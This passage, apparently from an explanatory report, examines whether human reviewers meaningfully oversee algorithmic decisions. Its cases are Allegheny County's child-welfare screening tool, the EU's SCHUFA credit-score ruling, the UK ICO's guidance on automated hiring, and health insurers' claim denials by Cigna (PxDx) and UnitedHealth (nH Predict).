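| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

These figures suggest that the workers kept most of the tool's larger disparity out of their decisions, but the gap in those decisions was barely smaller than before the tool arrived.

The size of the tool's gap between Black and white children depends on the cut-off. In the corrected data, a cut-off of 15 would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated about 47%. Investigating only the children in the tool's mandatory group would have covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That 11.7-point gap is much smaller than the 17.9-point one, though still larger than the workers' gap.

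A gap can exist even when decisions are fair, since children in one group may face more danger or need more help. The accuracy of the decisions also matters. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original data but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better.

### Why workers departed from the score

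In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched nine screeners and four supervisors at work and interviewed them. Staff said that the tool did not properly account for the allegation itself. One screener handled a report about a single mother of four who was allegedly using drugs. The screener considered the score of 11 low but recommended an investigation because of the combination of drugs, young children, a recent truancy report and serious dental problems. Only one or two of these factors would not have been enough.

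In another case the score was 20. The family had been reported many times before and had used public mental health services more than 50 times. The screener still wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and there was little point in investigating the home.

Nine of the thirteen thought the tool scored families with long public records too high and families who could pay for private care too low. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account of the research, quotes one worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant to the present. Black families in the county have more contact with public systems on average, so discounting old records would narrow the racial gap even if nobody intended it. Five screeners did consider race, but said they did so to allow for bias among the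 people who report families. The county disputes part of the staff's view of the tool, stating that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families.

These interviews took place three years after the decisions they are meant to explain, and the researchers showed staff figures on racial disparity before asking about fairness. People may also find fault with a score mainly because it contradicts them. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. When a score differed from their own decision, they attributed the difference to the algorithm's reliance on historical data and lack of context, and they rarely changed the decision. Their criticisms may be right, but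 someone who explains away every disagreement will reject good scores as well as bad ones.

Still, the Allegheny staff had much of what a reviewer needs. They had the same records as the tool, plus the caller's account, which the tool did not use. A colleague at the next desk might remember the family or the person who reported it. Many had learned to make these decisions before any score existed. Supervisors also used their authority to override the tool. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors declined to investigate 21% of the children with the mandatory label. That figure covers a somewhat longer period than De-Arteaga and colleagues studied and uses a different count.

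### The developers' evaluation and its critics

Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, who wrote *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities* with Rittenhouse, helped to develop the tool. The paper compares decisions before and after the tool arrived, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. The three researchers dismiss a comparison with a tool that decides alone as "purely theoretical", because the county never meant to use it that way.

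Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child than one that involved only white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest, at 6 points, among reports scored 18 to 20, most of which the county investigates by default. The racial gap in removals from home within three months also fell, by about 1.7 points, but that estimate is less certain.

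This suggests that the tool reduced the disparity in workers' decisions, whereas Cheng and colleagues credit workers with reducing the disparity the tool would have produced. Both can be true because the comparisons have different baselines. Before 2016, staff investigated high-scoring reports about Black children more often than equally high-scoring reports about white children. The default raised the rate for both groups, but more for white children. The gap among the highest scores therefore shrank because the county limited discretion, which is evidence against the idea that more freedom to override always makes decisions fairer. This reduction lasted, but the overall reduction faded over the years.

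An earlier evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), which the county commissioned, had more mixed results. As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate but may have made decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate. It reduced the racial gap in investigations but possibly widened the racial gap in accuracy. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group examined the tool's design and were more critical. In the ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, they warn that the tool could produce unequal rates of investigation, and argue that its designers made policy choices when they chose one model over another. Screeners have no say in those choices, although they can discount the score in individual cases.

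### Later outcomes and new staff

Most of these evaluations judge a decision by what happened to the child afterwards. Rittenhouse and colleagues, for example, count a decision not to investigate as a mistake if the child enters foster care within six months. By this measure, mistakes became 22% less common for white children and 11% less common for Black children after the tool was introduced. But a child can suffer harm without entering foster care, and removal from home is itself a decision by officials and a court. An investigation can also affect the outcome, because investigators may find a reason for removal or arrange help that makes it unnecessary. Whether a child later enters foster care therefore does not prove whether an investigation was right.

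The county's own descriptions are unclear about what the score predicts. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years. The department previously described it as a prediction of future involvement with child welfare, which is closer to what the models estimate.

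*Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool elsewhere, in which access to the score reduced racial disparity among low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that access to the score also reduced hospital admissions for child injuries, which are a better test because the agency does not decide whether injuries occur. They think the score may have freed workers to concentrate on other important details of the allegation. The effect on racial disparity may not carry over to Allegheny County, where about half of the reports involve Black children, because only 4% of the children in contact with the trial agency were Black.

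The staff in the wrong-score study had also learned to interpret the records without a score, an advantage that may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after 2016 would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners' decisions follow the score more closely than those of senior staff who worked there before the tool. New staff might simply be using a good score well, and closer agreement does not show how they would react to a bad one. But it is what one would expect if screeners need to have worked without the tool to be able to work independently of it. Experienced staff can lose practice too, a risk that also worries clinicians who use AI.

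Rittenhouse and colleagues note that, before the tool was introduced, screeners did not learn what happened to families after they made a recommendation. With experience, they became skilled at reading files and questioning callers, but they had little chance to find out which of their predictions were wrong.

### The tool's present status

The county still uses the tool, though it has revised the model several times. Since November 2018 the model has not used receipt of public assistance as a predictor, and it now predicts only removal from home. In the version that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe, staff don't see the numerical score for reports at either extreme. A score above 17 with a child aged 16 or under produces a "High Risk Protocol" notice, and the county investigates unless a supervisor decides otherwise. A score below 11 with no child under 12 produces a recommendation not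 to investigate, which staff can reject without special approval. Because only high-score overrides need approval, it is easier for staff to override the tool to add an investigation than to avoid one.

In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, had filed a complaint the previous October for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care, according to Fortune (2023). Another Associated Press report describes the inquiry as an investigation, while ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes the department as considering a formal one. In July 2026 *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a newsletter critical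 of such tools, described the inquiry as still open, with no public findings.

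## When a score counts as the decision: credit in Germany and hiring in the UK

Screeners in Allegheny County read the records and hear the caller's account whatever score the tool produces. In a bank or a personnel department, a low score may settle the matter, with a member of staff only clicking "refuse". European data protection law restricts decisions made by computers alone, so courts and regulators there have had to decide how much a person must do before a decision counts as theirs.

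### Article 22 and the nominal reviewer

The main rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing human behaviour solely by automated means.

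The right works as a ban with three exceptions. An organisation may take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it takes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

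These duties give organisations a reason to put a person at the end of the process. A lender that automates its refusals has to fit them into one of the exceptions, explain its scoring and keep staff ready to hear objections. If an employee clicks "refuse" each time, the lender can argue that Article 22 does not apply. The click takes a few seconds, and a lender that only wants to avoid the article has no reason to pay staff to spend longer reviewing the application.

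In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than a token review. But according to Noguera, in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, the general understanding in the market was that Article 22 did not apply if a person took the last step, even when that person relied heavily on an automatically generated score. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, first interpreted the article in December 2023, in a case about such a score.

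### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies banks and other businesses with information about consumers' creditworthiness. It does not lend money itself. To estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, it assigns that person to a group with similar characteristics and looks at how the group's members have behaved. Loomis objected to this kind of group data being used when he was sentenced.

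A bank refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) reports, and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighed them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only passed information to its customers, and that they made the decisions.

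In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which doubted SCHUFA's defence and thought that the score normally determines whether and how the business receiving it will deal with the person. It asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision if that business "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice answered more than five years after OQ's complaint, and by then SCHUFA said it had erased the disputed score.

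Noguera notes that an employee of the bank made the final decision to refuse the loan. Both companies could therefore deny that they had taken an automated decision. SCHUFA could say that its automatic process had not decided anything, and the bank could say that a person had made its decision.

### Why the Court of Justice treated the score as a decision

The court split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. The second condition was met because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which in data protection law means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone. On the third, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that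 banks refuse consumers with an insufficient score a loan "in almost all cases". A score with that much influence affects the applicant significantly, so SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions.

The court also reasoned that if the score merely prepared the bank's decision, as SCHUFA argued, applicants would lose their right to an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe them one, because it had made no decision, and the bank could not provide one, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Companies could then get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

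The court therefore held that a credit agency takes an automated decision when it produces a score automatically and another business draws strongly on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. This applies even if a bank employee makes the final decision.

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court relied partly on the judge's assurance that the score had made no difference. The Court of Justice relied on a finding about how banks usually respond to low scores, so nobody had to establish what the employee who refused OQ's loan was thinking.

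Under the ruling, a credit agency whose scores count as decisions can still produce them if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. A German law on scoring might serve as legal authorisation, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about whether it was compatible with the GDPR, partly because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

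A later ruling strengthened the right to an explanation. In February 2025, Rijo reports, the Court of Justice held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must put its claim before an authority or a court rather than simply refuse to answer. An Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025, when it gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the required information. Loomis had no comparable right to learn how Northpointe calculated his score.

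### How strong is "strongly"?

The court did not say how closely a bank must follow a score to count as one that "draws strongly" on it. Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but the court did not decide whether refusal in 70% of cases would be. The tools in Dane County and Allegheny County seem to have changed some people's outcomes, although the judge and the screeners often did not follow them.

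The refusal rate for low scores is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Take two imaginary banks:

| | Share of low scorers refused | Share of high scorers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 95% | 10% |
| Bank B | 95% | 90% |

Both banks refuse almost all applicants with low scores. But Bank B refuses nearly everyone, so an applicant's score makes little difference to its decision. A court that looked only at low scorers would treat the two banks alike.

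Even Bank A's figures do not prove that its staff defer to the score, since careful officers would also refuse most low scorers if the score is accurate. To tell careful agreement from deference, one would need to know how long officers spend on each file, or what they do when the score is low but the rest of the application is strong. The Court of Justice did not have to examine this, because it accepted the Wiesbaden court's description of the banks.

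The court also did not say who has to prove that a bank draws strongly on a score. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its basic principles, but SCHUFA does not see how the bank's staff use its scores. The bank has that information and little reason to volunteer it. An applicant knows only that the bank refused her own application, and one refusal cannot show a pattern. A regulator that can demand the bank's records is much better placed to prove it, but in OQ's case the regulator had sided with SCHUFA.

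Verfassungsblog points out that, under the ruling, the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it as the only criterion and mere information when another treats it as one factor among several. Yet the agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers, who also include landlords, employers and insurers, will use the scores. One solution Verfassungsblog suggests is to treat every credit agency score as a decision. American law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how lenders use the scores.

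This would be easier to apply, and it would give people an explanation without a dispute about what happens inside the bank. But because Article 22 is a ban as well as a right to information, an agency would need to fit all its scores into one of the exceptions, including scores that lenders barely consider. It might be better to require an explanation for every score and keep the ban for scores that settle the outcome, but that would take new legislation.

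The judgment also leaves open whether the bank's own refusal fell under Article 22. The court remarked that even if it did, the bank could not explain the score. The question matters most for a lender that calculates its own scores, like the bank with the car-loan officer, because no outside agency can be held responsible for the score and the court's argument about circumvention concerned an arrangement between three parties. It would be odd if a bank could escape the ruling by moving the scoring in-house, but a court would probably have to ask directly whether the officer's review was meaningful.

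### Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered that question in April 2023, about eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, in claims that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court held that the decisions were still automated, because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. It also ordered Ola to explain how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers' work.

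Under the Uber ruling, the company has to show what its reviewers do. This is sensible because it hires them, sets their workload and keeps the records, while a driver who has lost his account can only guess.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over other account closures. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French authority that worked with the Dutch one, traces the case to a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud. It had also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all, so it did not have to judge the quality of any review.

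Uber has appealed, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026), which places the conduct between 2018 and 2022. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports that Uber considers the fine disproportionate and says people are now involved in such decisions. Whether Article 22 still applies will depend on what those people do.

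### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission wants to amend Article 22's exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that the amendment would weaken the test of necessity by letting a company justify automation by the way it had designed its service, even if people could have made the decisions. Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign group that opposes much of the package.

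If she is right, the amendment would make nominal reviewers less useful, because more companies could automate decisions openly. Those companies would still have to give people an explanation and a chance to contest the decision, but people would lose some of the protection of a ban that applies whether or not they object.

Member states appear to have resisted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, seemed to have removed it. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. That position may differ from the early draft, and the Commission's idea could return in the negotiations that follow. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, those negotiations could not begin in October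 because the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position. Article 22 remains in force unchanged in the meantime.

### The UK's new definition

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since rewritten the rule on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This writes into law a requirement that EU regulators had stated only in guidelines.

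The new law also removes the general requirement to show that an automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by explicit consent. An organisation can generally automate significant decisions as long as it applies the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, and Article 22D allows ministers to specify what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

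The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, human involvement is meaningful if the person meets five criteria. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
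- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria match the usual conditions for responsibility quite well. Authority and timing give the reviewer control over the outcome, and training and access to the data give her the knowledge she needs.

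The ICO wants organisations to meet the criteria for every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If a manager checks five rejections in every hundred, the other 95 people have had no human involvement in their cases. Spot checks are a good way to estimate how often a system goes wrong, but they do not correct mistakes in the files that nobody checks.

The review also has to come before the organisation applies the decision. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system automatically decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, with no human looking at a case unless the customer challenges the result. That decision is solely automated, even though a person may later reverse it. The fact that people designed the system doesn't change this, because they did so long before it assessed any particular customer. An employee who only types in the data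 doesn't change it either.

By contrast, the ICO considers human involvement meaningful when a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness and a personnel manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager can look at the dates and decide that a warning would be unfair. The ICO also asks organisations to record how the person was involved. It asks them to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, because reviewers find complex profiles hard to explain or challenge.

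When an organisation applies a simple rule automatically, the ICO does not count this as a decision by the system. For example, a shop can decide which payment cards to accept and let software reject the others. A company's rule to reject anyone with a score below 60 is different, because the score itself evaluates the person. In the ICO's example of a lettings platform, software that assesses people's rental history and payment behaviour does make a decision about them.

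The ICO's criteria concern what the reviewer does in each case, whereas the Court of Justice's SCHUFA test depends on how far the outcome follows the score. An officer could meet all five ICO criteria and still agree with nearly every low score. The draft does not require reviewers to form their own view before they see the system's output, nor does it require organisations to show that their reviewers catch errors. An organisation could therefore comply even if its reviewers correct very little. The SCHUFA test has the opposite problem, because it could catch a bank whose staff work carefully with an accurate score.

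The guidance still appears to be a draft, although the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO planned to publish the final version that summer. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases. It does not expect the code to take effect before 2027. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO was still collecting evidence for the code from companies that build or use AI agents. The five criteria are best read as the regulator's current interpretation, which could still change.

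### What the regulator found among employers

The ICO published a report on employers' use of automated recruitment tools on the same day as the draft. It had spoken to more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The tools typically score each candidate's suitability or "fit" by analysing written applications, interview answers or skills tests. The recruiter decides how much weight to give qualities that suit the job, such as adaptability.

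Most of the employers believed they were using the tools to support decisions. They generally required hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates for the next stage by hand, according to the chapter *Meaningful human involvement* in the ICO's report. They argued that this made the human involvement meaningful. The ICO concluded from the evidence that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

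The main problem was how managers treated low scores. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Some managers rubber-stamped these rejections, and others did not intervene at all. Employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers with many applications to review from relying too much on the scores.

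The ICO's sample of about thirty employers is not representative, and the ICO does not give the share of rejections made without a proper review. Its findings show that the practice exists among employers who thought they were avoiding it, but not how common it is nationally. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. That figure is only a rough guide because it relies on what people told a company that sells services to recruiters.

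The EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated hiring decisions as the subject of their joint enforcement work for 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### Green, amber and red

The ICO describes an employer whose tool rates each candidate green, amber or red. The hiring manager can see everyone's ratings and answers, and she has been trained to review all the scores. In practice she prioritises the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated.

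Suppose, for example, that 500 people apply and each application takes six minutes to read properly. The manager reads all the green applications and a third of the amber ones.

| Rating | Candidates | Applications read properly | Rejected without a proper reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Amber | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Red | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The manager has spent ten hours reading and has clicked on all 500 candidates, but only 100 have had a real review. The employer therefore has a human in the loop only for those 100. By the ICO's reasoning, the 400 without a real review include the amber candidates whose applications she did not open.

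The arrangement also affects which of the tool's mistakes the manager can correct. Suppose the tool wrongly rates ten weak candidates green and thirty strong candidates red. The manager reads only the green applications and notices eight of the ten weak candidates. She has caught 80% of the mistakes among the green candidates and 20% of all forty mistakes, but none of the wrongful rejections.

The employer may well be satisfied with this, because its manager often disagrees with the tool and reads carefully before hiring anyone. It never sees the candidates the tool marked red at work, so it has little chance to learn that some of them were good. The thirty strong candidates lose out, and they can't tell from a rejection email that nobody read their answers.

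The Allegheny screeners caught scores that were too low, but they handled every report, whatever its score. The hiring manager uses the rating to decide which applications to read, so however good her judgment is, she never sees the information that might show her a red rating was wrong.

The employer could not fix this by asking her to click more slowly. A button that rejects all 300 red candidates at once would not change much either, because the separate clicks added nothing. It is similarly unclear what a doctor's signature adds when insurers' doctors sign denials in batches.

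### Reviewing every case or admitting automation

The ICO tells employers in this position either to involve a person meaningfully in every decision about every candidate or to accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards.

A recruiter who takes the first option goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, weighs the tool's recommendations against other information such as CVs, and decides on each candidate. In the example, this would take 50 hours of reading instead of ten. The tool might still improve her decisions by drawing attention to things she would have missed, but it would save her little time. As the ICO acknowledges, employers buy these tools to reduce human labour. She also might not read the 300th red application with an open mind, since she has seen the rating and expects to reject the candidate.

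An employer that chooses the second option can let the tool reject people, but it must tell candidates so and provide a person who can hear their objections and change the result. If thirty of the 400 candidates without a proper review challenge their rejections, and each challenge takes twenty minutes, the manager's work grows from ten hours to twenty. These candidates will have told her what they think the tool got wrong, which may make mistakes easier to find.

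Review on request has weaknesses too, including the burden on applicants that Green criticises. Candidates who are used to rejection may not ask for one, and those who complain are not necessarily those whom the tool treated worst. If the employer has filled the job by the time it hears an objection, a successful challenge achieves little. The person who hears the objection can also defer to the score as readily as the manager did. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO also expects employers to test regularly for bias, which could reveal patterns that no single candidate would notice.

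If a tool uses sensitive data, such as information about a candidate's health, the employer may automate the decision only on narrow grounds, such as the candidate's explicit consent. Where the law allows both human and automated decisions, an employer could presumably combine them by having a person properly review some candidates and applying the safeguards for automated decisions to the rest. The employer would need to know which candidates were in each group, and the records that the ICO asks for would help with that.

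Because the UK permits most automated decisions, a British employer has less to gain from a nominal reviewer than a company that faces the EU's ban. It still has some incentive to use one, since the safeguards for automated decisions cost money and candidates may dislike hearing that software rejected them. But an employer that admits to automation can no longer cite a manager's approval when a candidate complains. It has to defend its choice of tool, weights and cut-off, which did more to produce the rejection than the manager did.

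## Health insurers' claim denials signed by doctors

The hiring manager in the ICO's example reads the applications that the tool favours and hardly looks at the ones it rejects. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, does the reverse for some claims. Software pays the claims that pass its test, and a doctor decides whether to refuse the rest. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Having a doctor check the claims that fail should be better for patients, because those are the cases in which the software could wrongly cost them money, but the check does little for them if the doctor has only a second or two for each claim.

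### How PxDx works

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in autumn 2021 because of persistent bone pain. It confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was "not medically necessary". A medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that she had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

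His claim had gone through PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When doctors bill an insurer, they enter one code for the test or treatment and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses it accepts as reasons for each procedure, and software compares the codes with the list. Cigna automatically pays the claims that match, and the software sends the rest to a medical director as proposed denials. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took about ten seconds.

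Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whose team built the system, said that Cigna used to pay many cheap claims because reviewing them cost more than paying. Former executives said an ordinary denial, which involves a nurse and a doctor, could cost up to a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. An ordinary review could have cost more than that, so the denials would have been worth making only if doctors spent almost no time on them.

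### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

According to the internal documents that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Taking five minutes per claim, enough to open a file and read the relevant notes, would have required 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time on these claims for the two months.

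Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds, but the number of denials in its monthly scorecards also suggests that reviews were very short. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she worked forty hours a week and did nothing else, she had about ten seconds for each. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, and there are only 1,416 hours in those two months. ProPublica relied on former Cigna doctors to interpret the scorecards, and Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them.

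In ten seconds, a doctor can confirm the software's finding that two codes don't match, but she can't find out whether the patient has another condition that would justify the test. She therefore probably catches almost none of the denials that are wrong for this reason, and patients have to find those mistakes themselves.

Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. He then went to an outside reviewer, who found seven months after the test that it had been justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If 30,000 of the 300,000 denials were wrong and patients successfully appealed 10% of those, the other 27,000 would stand unless a doctor's office resubmitted the claim with a different code.

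### Cigna's reply

In a July 2023 statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said it used the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening. It also said that the review happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care, and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for claims it refuses. On its website, Cigna adds that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, that doctors can resubmit a claim with an updated code, and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna also says that a doctor reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

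Cigna is right that PxDx is not AI in the usual sense, because it doesn't learn from data or estimate anything. Its claim that PxDx is not an algorithm, which Cigna (2025) repeated in court, is harder to accept, because "algorithm" normally means any fixed procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Neither label affects what the doctor contributes. If the two codes are enough to determine whether a test was necessary, she has nothing left to judge; otherwise, she needs the patient's file.

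Most of Cigna's other points are also compatible with ProPublica's account. The 94% figure describes the claims that never reach a doctor. The limit of 50 claims per batch doesn't restrict how fast a doctor works through them. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a full batch takes one minute.

Cigna also compares PxDx with Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 or with disabilities, which rejects claims that lack an appropriate diagnosis code. ProPublica objects that Medicare's automatic system does not reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna's letter to van Terheyden, by contrast, gave him a medical conclusion over a doctor's signature. Telling him that his doctor's code was not on the insurer's list would have been true and easy to act on.

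### The court and the button

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because medical directors approved the denials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this argument. In the court's view, that wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court also let the patients pursue a claim under a California law that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The court thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each insurance claim, as the patients alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

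The court has not found that Cigna's doctors worked in this way. At that stage it had to assume the allegations were true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation. Cigna maintains in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

The court also ruled partly in Cigna's favour, dismissing the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves. It removed three of the six original plaintiffs from the remaining claims because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not processed their bills. The remaining dispute is therefore about how Cigna made its decisions. A patient could be entitled to a doctor's judgment even if a careful doctor would also have refused to pay.

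Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October 2026 the patients asked to represent a class of 3 million members (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). Both sides are due to keep filing arguments on that request until March 2027, so a trial is unlikely before late that year.

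### nH Predict and the 1% target

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns staff who may have known a good deal about their patients but had little freedom to act on it. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth makes nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a person will need after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with about six million others in its database, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Several insurers have used nH Predict for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover about half of the people on Medicare.

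Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance division paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in violation of the patients' insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

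HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. No court has made a finding about this. UnitedHealth says the algorithm was not used to make coverage decisions and does not dictate how long patients stay, according to The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026).

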